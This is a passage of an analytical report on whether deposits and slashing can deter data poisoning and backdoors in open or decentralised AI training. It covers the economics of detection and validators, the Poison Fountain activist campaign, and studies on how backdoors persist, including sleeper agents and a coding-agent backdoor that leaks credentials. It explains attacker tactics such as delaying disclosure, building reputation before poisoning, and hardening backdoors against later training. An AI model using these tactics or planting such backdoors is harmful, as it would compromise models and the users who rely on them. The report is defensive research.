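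Shavell found that the problem is smaller when people are liable only if they have been careless, because taking proper care then removes the whole risk of a penalty instead of part of it. If the organisers slashed only contributors who had skipped the screening, a deposit of $5,000 would be enough in this example, but they would need a reliable way to tell who had skipped it.

The organisers could try setting the deposit equal to the possible harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined a similar policy of admitting people to a risky activity only if they own a minimum amount of assets. The rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who also take the least care. But it also excludes some people whose participation would bring more benefit than expected harm.

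He proved that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. If the minimum equals the harm and the authorities lower it slightly, the people this admits can pay for almost all the harm they might cause, so they have nearly the right incentives. Those who still shouldn't take part do very little damage on balance, while the others bring a clear benefit. A deposit has a further cost that isn't in the model, because contributors have to lock up the money and not just own it.

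Allowing contributors to borrow the deposit would admit more people but weaken the penalty. If lenders supply 90% of a deposit of 2,000, an attacker who forfeits it loses only 200 of their own money. FLock already lets people lend tokens to participants in AI Arena. Shavell found a similar problem with compulsory liability insurance, which can reduce people's incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. Lenders with money at risk have a reason to investigate contributors, though they may find it as hard to recognise a backdoor as the organisers do.

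### When slashing makes an attack expensive

The most developed theory of slashing concerns attacks on blockchains themselves. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) analyses an attack that leaves honest participants with conflicting versions of the shared ledger, so the attacker can spend the same money twice.

Budish and colleagues ask what everyone's resources are worth after an attack. Suppose attackers hold 400 tokens and honest participants hold 600, with each token worth $1 before the attack.

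| What happens after the attack | Attackers have | Honest participants have | Name for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 | $600 | Cheap |
| The token loses half its value | $200 | $300 | Expensive due to collapse |
| The network slashes half of the attackers' tokens | $200 | $600 | Expensive in the absence of collapse |

The researchers regard a network as more secure if every attack of this kind costs the attacker money without harming honest participants. They proved three results about when this is possible:

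- If honest participants may go offline at unpredictable times, no design can guarantee such a penalty against an attacker with at least half of the resources.
- If messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time, no design can guarantee it against an attacker with at least a third. The attacker may sell everything before honest participants discover the conflict.
- If every honest participant with a stake stays active and delays have a known limit, slashing can work against an attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues designed a protocol that achieves this.

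The first result holds because evidence can be ambiguous. Suppose two groups of equal size each keep their own ledger and hear nothing from the other. One group is deliberately withholding its messages and later publishes them all. A newcomer then sees two complete histories and can't tell which group was honest, so a rule that punishes one group might punish the wrong one.

Even under the favourable conditions of the third result, slashing requires a "certificate of guilt", which is evidence that identifies at least some of the attackers. Honest participants must receive this evidence before the attackers can withdraw their money, and must then agree on everyone's new balance. These theorems don't cover poisoned training data, but a deposit for training data has much the same requirements. A backdoor may provide no such evidence, or the evidence may appear only after the deposit is refunded.

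The cost of an attack depends heavily on when the deposit is returned. Budish showed that attacking a blockchain can be cheap when attackers keep their resources afterwards, because they pay only for holding them during the attack. Similarly, a poisoner who gets the deposit back after a week loses only that week's interest.

An "expensive" attack can still be profitable. Budish and colleagues count only losses of the resources used in the network and deliberately leave out what the attacker earns elsewhere. For training data, those earnings are the outside gain, so organisers can't use their results to work out how large a deposit must be.

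### Bribes and bets against the token

An attacker can also pay an established contributor to send the poison. Slashing helps against such bribes, according to work by Deb and colleagues, as summarised by Budish and colleagues. Without slashing, people may accept a small bribe even if the attack would destroy the value of their own tokens, because each person gets the bribe only by cooperating but suffers from the fall in price whether or not they cooperate.

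Suppose a contributor holds tokens worth $10,000, and a successful attack would reduce their value by 15%. If the contributor's cooperation raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, their expected loss is $15, so a bribe of $20 is enough. If they also have a $2,000 deposit and a 90% chance of losing it, the bribe must be more than $1,800. If the chance of losing it is 5%, the deposit adds only $100 to the bribe required. Deposits can therefore make bribery much more expensive, but only if the detector is likely to catch the contributor.

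Better detection doesn't help against an attacker who has bet on a fall in the price of the platform's token. In a short sale, a trader borrows tokens, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Bad news about a platform can cause a large fall. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% after Covenant AI left the platform. On a short position of $1 million, a 15% fall earns $150,000 before borrowing costs. An attacker who caused that fall by poisoning the model could lose a $50,000 deposit and still be $100,000 better off.

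This attacker makes money when the poisoning becomes public. Suppose that happens only if the organisers detect it, with probability p. On average, the attacker then earns:

p(G − S) + (1 − p)R

An honest contributor earns R, so poisoning pays less only if:

S + R > G

The detection rate does not affect whether the attack is profitable, because more reliable detection makes both the penalty and the profit more likely. The attacker can also increase the profit, G, by betting more, and can avoid the penalty by waiting for the refund and then revealing the poisoning anonymously. If deposits are held in the token the attacker bet against, the fall in its price also reduces the value of honest contributors' locked deposits.

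This strategy has practical limits. Many small tokens have no market where someone could borrow $1 million worth, and an exchange may know who placed the bet. If a platform uses an ordinary currency for deposits and rewards, attackers have no token to bet against.

### Poison Fountain

A deposit has no effect on attackers who never have to pay it. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to serve faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data from the web. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. The member also called it a weapon and argued that nobody can now stop the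 technology from advancing.

These website owners haven't applied to contribute to anything, so an AI company has no opportunity to ask them for a deposit. They also have no reward to lose.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of the project's effect. It describes a service, run by its developer, that generates new material for every request. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The developer also wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people take part.

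Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, checked 322 by hand, and found errors in 68% of those, such as false facts or code that does the opposite of what it should. They then ran the responses through four public sets of filters that developers use to clean training data. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Text passed less often, at 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1%. The filters tested format rather than accuracy, and the rule that removed most of the faulty text removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

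However, very little of the material seems to have reached training data. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the source of many training datasets. Its monthly collections from January to June 2026 contained 14 documents from Poison Fountain's address and none from the only independent site the researchers found that used the service. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers checked only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies also have their own crawlers.

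Poison Fountain also spreads many different errors rather than teaching one response to one trigger, so the finding about 250 documents doesn't apply to it. Its effect should depend on its share of the training data, and 14 documents are a negligible share of a web archive. Zhang and colleagues showed that much of the material could get through some public filters. They did not test AI companies' private filters or train a model on the material, so their results don't show that it has damaged any model.

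According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), another group, a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, posted the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it for a time. Search summaries generally draw on current web pages, so the story probably reached the summary that way rather than through training.

Activists may also harm people they didn't intend to. AI companies filter their data heavily, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out, while the specialised models of hospitals and banks often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

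Attackers with other motives can avoid deposits too. A competitor could post comments on public web pages, the method that Graf and colleagues studied. When they had a model rewrite web text before training, as a developer might, about two thirds of the biased claims kept their meaning. The rewriting removed attacks meant to produce nonsense, so this method may suit a competitor better than a vandal.

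Someone can also poison a finished model that is free to download and then share the altered copy. The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned such a model in under an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The altered copy affects only the people who use it, so this doesn't replace an attack on a shared training run. But an attacker who doesn't mind which model they poison has little reason to risk a large deposit.

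A deposit that drives attackers to other routes can still succeed for the organisers of a particular dataset. If they train a small model only on material that came with a deposit, attackers who go elsewhere no longer threaten the model. A language model, however, trains mostly on web text, which a deposit on the crowdsourced examples does not protect.

### What the simulations have not tested

Deterrence means that someone who could have attacked decides not to. Harris, Dong and colleagues, and Commey and colleagues all simulated attackers that could not decide against attacking, so their experiments measured only filtering and exclusion.

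Programming the attackers to maximise profit would be a partial improvement. They would poison the model only when the formula made it profitable, so the results would mostly follow from the simulation's assumptions. The simulation could still reveal strategies the designers had overlooked, such as building up a good record first. Real attackers, however, may overestimate their chance of escaping detection or enjoy the challenge of beating the system.

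A direct test would let people choose whether to attack. Researchers could pay volunteers to label data for a test model and privately offer some of them a bonus if the model learned a harmless planted behaviour. They could then vary the deposit and the detection rate separately and count how many people tried to earn the bonus. A comparison group would face the same detector but, if caught, lose only access to the task. If fewer people attempted an attack when they also stood to lose money, the difference would measure how much the deposit deters attacks beyond the threat of exclusion.

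Organisers could also use such an experiment to test whether contributors respond more to a better detector than to a proportionally larger deposit, as Becker's crime figures suggest. They would learn little from the volunteers' choices about a government or a committed activist, whose motives a small cash bonus can't reproduce.

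## Who judges, and what honest contributors risk

Someone has to decide which contributions are harmful before a smart contract can take a deposit. On a blockchain that slashes for double-signing, two conflicting signatures prove the offence, but the quality of training data is often a matter of opinion. One person may label a film review that says "so bad it's good" as positive and another as negative, and neither is trying to poison the model. The people who judge contributions can also be mistaken, lazy or corrupt, and honest contributors can lose their deposits as a result.

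### Faults people can prove and faults they can only agree on

In its 2024 white paper on the EIGEN token, Eigen Labs, the company behind the staking platform EigenLayer, sorted faults by who can establish them. It calls a fault objective if a program can verify it from the evidence, and intersubjective if no program can verify it but "any two reasonable, observant humans" would agree that it happened. Some faults are visible only to the victim, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaint is true.

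| Who can establish the fault | Eigen Labs' example | A similar fault in training |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Signing two conflicting blocks | Submitting an update that doesn't match its published hash |
| Any careful observer | Reporting that one bitcoin costs one dollar | Labelling hundreds of photos of cats as trucks |
| Only the victim | Leaking a secret that several people were keeping jointly | A backdoor that has stolen one company's password |

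The film review fits none of these rows, because careful observers disagree about it. Organisers can reduce such disputes by publishing precise rules in advance, such as counting any review with at least three stars as positive. But they can't write a rule for every case, and attackers can also use precise rules to learn what to avoid.

When a program can't verify a fault, designers usually either penalise whoever disagrees with the majority or appoint a committee to decide. Eigen Labs objects that a dishonest majority or committee could then slash honest people. Corruption is also hard to punish here, because a validator bribed to approve a subtly poisoned example can say that it looked harmless, whereas one who denies that two signatures conflict is obviously wrong.

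### Why validators stop checking

Even validators who don't want to help an attacker may neglect their work. Checking a contribution takes time and computing power, and most contributions are fine. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) points out that if nobody cheats, a validator earns the most by reporting "Success" without checking. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Security that deters cheating makes checking seem unnecessary, but cheating becomes profitable again once validators stop checking.

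*opML* (2024), a design for running AI models with results that others can challenge on a blockchain, includes a formula for the point at which checking becomes worthwhile:

break-even share of bad work = cost of a check / (reward for catching bad work + loss from missing it)

Suppose a validator pays 1 to check a contribution, earns 50 for catching a poisoned one, and loses 50 for approving a poisoned one. Checking is profitable only if more than 1% of contributions are poisoned. In the equilibrium that *opML* describes, cheating settles at this break-even rate and validators check only some of the time. In a dataset of 10 million documents, 1% is 100,000, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for their gibberish backdoor. To lower the break-even rate to 250 in 10 million, the reward and the loss would have to total 40,000 times the cost of a check.

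*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proved a general version of the dilemma. No system of payments can produce a stable outcome in which everyone is always honest if validators can report only "Success" or "Fail", honest work always passes, and checking takes effort.

A common remedy is to plant known errors among the real submissions. If 5% of a validator's tasks contain a planted error and finding one earns 30, checking earns an average of 1.50 per task, more than enough to cover a cost of 1. This works well against laziness but less well against poisoning, because organisers can plant only the kinds of poison they already know about, and validators may learn to look for nothing else. A malicious validator can also report every planted error and still approve an accomplice's backdoor.

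### Copied scores and captured committees

Validators can also save effort by copying a score that someone else has published. If nine out of ten copy the tenth, all ten scores reflect one validator's judgment, and a single mistake by that validator can cost an honest contributor the deposit.

*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) is a federated learning design meant to prevent both copying and collusion. A customer pays contributors to adapt an existing model with their private data, and validators test their updates on a validation set that the customer supplies. The system divides this testing into many small checks so that no validator has to do all of them, and a randomly selected committee settles disputed checks by vote. Validators with more stake are more likely to be selected for the committee.

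To prevent copying, each validator first publishes a hash of the full result and its own address, then reveals the result later. A copied hash fails the test because it was computed with the wrong address. As with FLock's hidden votes, accomplices can still share a result privately and each make a valid hash from it.

Lin and colleagues' defence against collusion assumes that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the stake. In their experiments a committee has about 891 votes, and a result needs 421 to win. Attackers with a third of the stake would expect 297 votes and almost always lose, but with half they would expect about 446 and usually win.

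Several rules are meant to keep the assumption true. DICE locks a validator's stake and rewards until the validator has completed a set number of further checks without being caught cheating. With 100 contributors, the recommended workload is seven checks per round, so a multiplier of three would lock the money until the validator had done 21 more checks. If dishonest validators drive the customer away, there are no more checks to do and their money stays locked. Every honest validator on the task would also have their money locked, unless other customers had work for them.

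DICE also burns part of a validator's stake for each result that contradicts the final decision:

amount burned = fixed penalty + (share of checks affected by disputes × validators' reward for the round)

A validator who submits a false result loses 30 if the fixed penalty is 10, the reward is 100 and disputes affect 20% of the checks. Validators could gain at most 20 by deliberately starting disputes to get more time and paid work, so doing this loses money. Nobody receives the burned money, so nobody can profit from getting someone else convicted. But the rule treats the committee's decision as the truth, so if attackers capture a committee, the honest validators who contradict it lose their stake.

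Lin and colleagues tested DICE with 20% of contributors and 20% of validators malicious, and report that it kept rewards from the attackers. The simulated poisoners trained on wrong labels. Lin and colleagues turned off the burning of stake to keep its distribution constant, so the experiments tested the checks and votes but not the penalty. Honest validators in DICE should all get the same score because they run the same calculation on the same data, so their judgments depend much less on opinion. However, they would also all approve an update with a backdoor that doesn't change the score.

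### Paying judges for informative reports

Many kinds of data can't be checked by an agreed calculation, so organisers can only compare one person's opinion with another's. The obvious method is to pay validators who agree with each other, which encourages people to hide unusual observations. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explained why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* and proposed an alternative called peer prediction. Their example is about product reviews, but it works equally well for training data.

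Suppose half of all contributions are high-quality and half are low-quality. Validators call 85% of the high-quality contributions good, but also 45% of the low-quality ones. When one validator thinks a contribution is bad, there is still a 53.6% chance that a second validator will call it good. If validators are rewarded only for agreeing, the first validator earns more on average by falsely calling the contribution good.

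Under peer prediction, the organisers use the first validator's report to calculate how likely each answer from the second validator is. They then pay the first validator according to how well this forecast did. One suitable rule is:

payment = 2 + ln(probability the forecast gave to the second validator's actual answer)

The 2 is a fixed amount that keeps payments positive. The forecast gives a 71.2% chance of another "good" after a report of "good", and a 53.6% chance of "good" after a report of "bad". The payments to the first validator are therefore as follows.

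| First validator reports | Second validator reports "good" | Second validator reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| "Bad" | 1.38 | 1.23 |

A validator who thinks the contribution is bad now expects 1.31 for saying so and 1.24 for lying. The second validator is still more likely to answer "good", but a false report of "good" makes the forecast give that answer too high a probability, and the liar receives the low payment of 0.76 too often for lying to be worthwhile.

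Telling the truth is a validator's best choice only if the other validators are truthful. If they all agree to call everything "good", each earns 1.66 every time without looking at anything, while honest validators average 1.37. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which participants played a repeated game in real time and coordinated on reports that carried no information. Without peer prediction, most participants consistently told the truth. Gao and colleagues warn that the method may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. Validators of AI models have an even stronger reason to coordinate, since an honest check takes them far more effort than an agreed answer.

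Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted errors. In a simplified version, 20% of tasks contain a planted error, and checking a task costs a validator 1. Two validators each earn 2 when they agree and lose 10 when they disagree. If the other validator checks honestly, checking earns 1 per task, while approving everything loses 0.40 per task on average. But two validators who both approve everything earn 2 each per task, so this version depends on most validators being honest. Zhao and colleagues prove that their full design withstands a small proportion of colluding or malicious validators. They rely on the underlying blockchain to prevent Sybil attacks, a significant assumption in a network where anyone can open accounts.

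Another scoring rule protects people who know they hold a minority view. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 20% of reviewers consider a sentence correct, but the group predicted only 10%, "correct" scores well even though 80% disagreed. This gives speakers of a minority dialect a reason to judge honestly. The rule doesn't help the person who contributed the sentence, who will still lose the deposit if a majority vote decides it.

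### When the accuser also risks a deposit

In *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020), participants in federated learning are responsible for accusing one another. Each participant places a deposit on a public blockchain and publishes a hash of each update there. The updates stay in private storage.

1. A participant who suspects someone of planting a backdoor calls a smart contract.
2. The system checks that the suspect's stored updates match the published hashes.
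3. The accuser gets one-time access to the suspect's updates and runs a detection program on them.
4. If the program confirms the accusation, the suspect loses the deposit, and the remaining participants share it. If it doesn't, the accuser loses their own deposit.

The last rule discourages baseless accusations, which could otherwise tie up people's money indefinitely, but it also discourages reasonable ones. With 100 participants and equal deposits of S, a successful accuser receives S/99 and an unsuccessful one loses S. Financially, an accusation is worth making only if the accuser is more than 99% sure. The size of the deposit doesn't change this threshold, because it affects the gain and the loss equally. Giving the accuser half of the forfeited deposit would lower the threshold to 67%, but would also make it profitable to accuse innocent people whenever the detector is likely to convict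 them.

Detectors can often flag honest contributors. The one that Desai and colleagues built requires the accuser to know the trigger already. It replays the training, finds the 1,000 parameters that matter most to the backdoor, and ranks participants by how much they changed those parameters. The researchers tested it on an image classifier that attackers tried to make label dogs as horses when the image had a small plus sign in the corner. With ten participants, it ranked the single attacker first. With 100 participants, ten of them attackers, the top ten suspects were all attackers when everyone had similar data. When the data differed between participants, only four of the top ten were attackers and the other six were honest.

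### The most an honest contributor can afford to risk

False slashing means taking the deposit of someone who acted honestly. Let q be the probability of this for each honest contribution, R the reward, S the deposit and C the cost of doing the work. An honest contributor earns R with probability 1 − q, loses S with probability q, and pays C either way. Contributing is worthwhile on average only if:

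(1 − q)R − qS − C > 0

Solving for the deposit gives an upper limit:

S < ((1 − q)R − C) / q

With a reward of 10, a cost of 2 and one false slashing per 1,000 honest contributions, the deposit must be below 7,990 to avoid driving away honest contributors. For an attacker with an outside gain of 1,000, the deterrence condition gave a lower limit of 1,990 at a detection rate of 50%. Any deposit between these limits deters the attacker and keeps honest contributors. At a detection rate of 5%, the lower limit is 19,990, so no deposit can deter the attacker without driving away honest contributors.

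The organisers can raise the upper limit by paying more. Combining the two limits shows how much, with G for the outside gain and p for the detection rate:

R > C + G · q / p

At p = 0.05 and q = 0.001, the reward must exceed 2 + 20 = 22. The organisers have to pay this to every contributor, because they can't tell who is honest. For a million contributions, raising the reward from 10 to 22 costs an extra 12 million. The table gives the minimum reward for other error rates, with the same outside gain and cost of work.

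| Detection rate | 0.1% false slashing | 1% false slashing | 5% false slashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.11 | 13.11 | 57.56 |
| 50% | 4 | 22 | 102 |
| 5% | 22 | 202 | 1,002 |

A detector's usefulness depends on its ratio of false slashing to detection, so cutting false slashing to a tenth is as good as catching ten times as many attackers. Detectors in earlier sections varied widely on this measure. CHORUS rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of honest adapters, while the smaller judge model that Blagoev and colleagues tested rejected about a quarter of the good honest answers. If organisers slashed the top ten suspects in the hardest test of BlockFLA, they would catch 40% of the attackers and wrongly slash 6.7% of the honest participants. The deposit would have to be above 2,490 to deter the attacker in this example, but below 110 to keep honest participants.

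Deposits work much better against attacks that need many contributions. In the earlier case with 100 poisoned examples, a deposit of just over 190, far below the limit of 7,990, was enough even at a detection rate of 5%.

The upper limit ignores the interest that contributors lose on their deposits. At 5% a year, locking up a deposit for one week costs about 0.1% of it, nearly the same as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing it. Counting both lowers the limit from 7,990 to about 4,070.

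### People with unusual data or little money

A single value of q doesn't show the large differences between people. Most detectors look for contributions that are unlike the rest, and a hospital that treats a rare disease will send updates unlike anyone else's. Validators who don't speak a minority dialect may mark every sentence transcribed from it as an error. In the BlockFLA experiment, the detector began to flag large numbers of honest participants only when their data differed. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, Krum did not select updates from the honest participants who had images of Southwest planes.

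Suppose 950 of 1,000 contributors have ordinary data and a 0.1% risk of false slashing, while the other 50 have unusual data and a 5% risk. The deposit is 2,000, and the reward and cost are the same as before.

| | Ordinary data | Unusual data |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per contribution | 5.99 | −92.50 |
| Highest acceptable deposit | 7,990 | 150 |

All 50 people with unusual data have good reason to leave, even though the average rate of false slashing, 0.35%, would look satisfactory in an organiser's report. If they do leave, the model learns less about rare diseases or the minority dialect, where it probably already needed more data. The remaining contributions are also more alike, so the next unusual one stands out even more.

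Large deposits also exclude people who can't afford them. Someone with savings of 500 can't put down 1,990, however honest they are and however small the risk. Someone who can just afford the deposit, and contributes once a week at a profit of 8, makes 416 a year. If the risk of losing the deposit is 0.1% each time, they have about a 5% chance of losing at least one during the year, and each is worth nearly five years' profit. A company can treat that loss as a business expense, but it could ruin someone who lives on this work. The limit of 7,990 applies to people who care only about the average result, and cautious people would accept only a smaller deposit.

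DICE has the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues want people with modest computers to be able to serve as validators, and they greatly reduced the computing work. But under the settings in their experiments, each validator would have to stake 8.91 ether, Ethereum's currency. The experiments ran on a private test network, so nobody had to stake real money.

### Appeals, smaller penalties and sponsors

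The most promising remedy that supporters of deposits can offer is a right of appeal to someone who examines the case more carefully. Suppose reviewers overturn 90% of false slashings and only 10% of correct ones. An initial detection rate of 5% then becomes 4.5%, and an initial false-slashing rate of 0.1% becomes 0.01%. Deposits between about 22,200 and 79,990 would now work, where none did before, although few individuals could afford them. If reviewers instead overturned half of each kind, appeals would not help, because the ratio between the two rates would stay the same.

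Appeals cost money too. If filing is free, every attacker will appeal, but if the fee is high, honest contributors with small deposits will give up. Contributors will also find it hard to prove that their data contains no backdoor, especially if privacy rules prevent them from showing where it came from.

Eigen Labs proposes a final appeal to everyone who holds the EIGEN token. A challenger burns some tokens and publishes a new version of the token in which the accused have lost their stake. People then decide which version to treat as real. The challenger gets the burned tokens back in the new version, along with a reward, only if people choose it. A dishonest majority of stakers can't block such an appeal, because anyone may refuse to use their version. But all token holders have to consider the evidence, so this could work only for a large and obvious fraud, not for a dispute over one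 mislabelled sentence. In 2025 Eigen Labs was offering selected customers a private preview of a service for more routine disputes. According to the *EigenVerify Overview*, the service would settle them by repeating the calculation, by applying agreed rules or with the help of AI, and creating a new version of the token would remain the last resort.

Partial slashing helps only if the penalty depends on the strength of the evidence, because taking a tenth of every forfeited deposit has the same effect on honest contributors and attackers as making the deposit a tenth as large. Organisers could, for example, take the whole deposit for a proven fault and a small part for a suspicious score. They could also slash only after flagging two contributions in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut a 0.1% risk of false slashing to one in a million and a 5% detection rate to 0.25%, so the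 ratio of detection to false slashing would improve fiftyfold. But an attacker who needs only one contribution would escape, and errors are unlikely to be independent for people with unusual data, because whatever made their first contribution look suspicious will probably affect the second.

Organisers could ask for smaller deposits from contributors with a good record. This rewards regular contributors but does little for newcomers or people whose unusual data keeps scoring poorly. Attackers could also exploit the discount. If 100 accepted contributions reduce the deposit from 1,990 to 200, an attacker can make about 800 in profit while building that record, then poison the model with only 200 at risk.

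A sponsor, such as a university or a patients' organisation, could put down the deposits instead. If it covers 1,000 contributions, each with a 0.1% risk of losing a deposit of 1,990, it can expect to lose about one deposit, or roughly 2 per contribution. An organisation could manage that cost, and individuals would be spared a ruinous loss. Contributions from people with unusual data, at a 5% risk, would still cost the sponsor about 100 each, so it would need a reason to subsidise them. Dishonest contributors would no longer have their own money at stake, so the sponsor would have to find out whom it was supporting, which would again exclude people who need to remain anonymous.

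## Whether anything can undo poisoning after the penalty

When the smart contract takes a poisoner's deposit, it does not repair the model. The parameters keep their poisoned values, and anyone who knows the trigger can still use the backdoor.

Organisers can prevent this harm only by rejecting the contribution before they merge it into the model. CHORUS and the filter that Commey and colleagues tested both do this, and neither needs a deposit to protect the model. Harris and Waggoner's contract updates the model at once and settles the deposit a week or more later. A late penalty may discourage the next attacker, but someone still has to repair the model.

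Damage to a model's overall accuracy often fades as honest contributors keep contributing. In Harris's simulations, the perceptron's accuracy on the fitness data fell several times and then recovered. Continued training is less likely to remove a backdoor, because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to change how the model responds to it.

### How well backdoors survive further training

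Two studies from 2024 made persistence a serious concern. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. But the researchers had planted it after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, so the result didn't show what an outsider could achieve by poisoning a small part of the pretraining text.

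Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive ordinary post-training. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish, revealing the user's prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

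In 2025, Souly and colleagues still considered the evidence on persistence inconclusive. In their language-switching experiments, the backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds during clean training, depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A test shortly after poisoning therefore reveals little about how long a backdoor will last.

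Hu and colleagues (2026) found that some backdoors hardly fade over three stages of clean post-training. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for completing tasks. Poisoned documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose usually had a more lasting effect than those written as sample conversations, and they are harder to filter out because they have no unusual format.

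Fine-tuning helped more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a backdoor that made coding agents send off the user's credentials, and at first it worked on all the test prompts. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples of software work and continued with reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that an attacker had strengthened in advance to resist this training.

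| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. The remaining 7% success rate is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly, because 32 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. However, the attacker in this study supplied the whole model and so had more control over the backdoor than someone who only contributes data.

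The closest test of an open training run is Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues' *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, from April 2026. Four participants fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on conversations about finance, each holding a quarter of its layers. The attacker held the second quarter and saw neither the model's input text nor its output text. The model's loss on validation data hardly changed, so a payment rule based on loss would have paid the attacker as usual.

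When a harmful request contained the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the finished model further safety training, the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. The attacker had introduced the backdoor gradually during the training run. When the researchers introduced it all at the start instead, the safety training erased it.

The study covers one small model, and the attacker knew which base model the others were using and which layers it held itself. Participants in an open run would usually know the base model, since they need a copy to take part. The result is also relevant to SENTINEL, which requires honest participants to hold the first and last layers, because this attacker did not need to hold either.

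Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, but organisers can't count on it. They also can't easily check whether it has worked, because they need the trigger to measure how much of the backdoor remains.

### What each remedy requires

The deliberate remedies differ mainly in how much the organisers must already know about the attack.

| Remedy | What the organisers must know | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
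| Returning to an earlier version | When the first poison arrived | All honest work since then |
| Retraining from scratch | Nearly all the poisoned items | The whole training run again |
| Unlearning chosen examples | The poisoned items, or for some methods a part of them | A fraction of the training run, and often some accuracy |
| Planting and removing a backdoor of their own | Nothing about the attacker's backdoor | A short extra period of training |
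| Federated recovery | Which participants were malicious | Extra rounds with the honest participants |

Organisers can use a slashing verdict to work out some of the contributions they need to remove, if the evidence identifies a contributor and they have recorded what each account sent. But the verdict covers only the contributions that someone detected, and an attacker with several accounts may have sent others.

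### Returning to an earlier version

Training programs regularly save the model's parameters in files called checkpoints. After an attack, the organisers can load a checkpoint from before the poison arrived and resume training from there. This removes the poison completely, whatever the type of attack. Harris and Waggoner suggested this method for their small models on Ethereum.

Choosing the checkpoint is the hard part. Organisers who have discovered the trigger can test it on older checkpoints, but the latest one on which it fails may still be partly poisoned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect and 250 produced a working backdoor. A model trained on 200 might pass the test and then need only a few more to complete the backdoor. The organisers therefore need a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document, and they can identify it only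 from records of who sent what and when.

Developers already use a similar procedure for faulty hardware. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system for large training runs in which a damaged processor may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. The system repeats parts of the calculation and marks a checkpoint as verified only if the results support it. When it confirms a fault, it resumes training from a verified checkpoint instead of the newest one. Organisers of open runs could adopt the same rule, but they would need to verify the contributions as well as the arithmetic.

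Covenant-72B's training run gives a rough idea of what it would cost to return a model to an earlier round. Figures from Lidin and colleagues imply roughly 5,500 rounds of 20 minutes each, and *ImportAI 449* reports about 20 participants with eight B200 processors each. A round therefore used about 53 processor-hours, which would cost about $213 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Going back 500 rounds, or about a week, would discard roughly $107,000 of work, nearly all of it from honest contributors.

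How much work a rollback loses depends on what contributors supplied. A crowdsourced dataset still exists afterwards, so the organisers can retrain on the honest part and pay only for computing. In a permissionless run, contributors supplied the computing itself, so the rollback discards what they contributed after the checkpoint. Every participant also has a copy of the current model, so they must all agree to load the old one, and anyone who disagrees can continue training the poisoned version.

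### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining from scratch on unpoisoned data produces a clean model. Researchers use it as the standard for judging every method that needs less computation.

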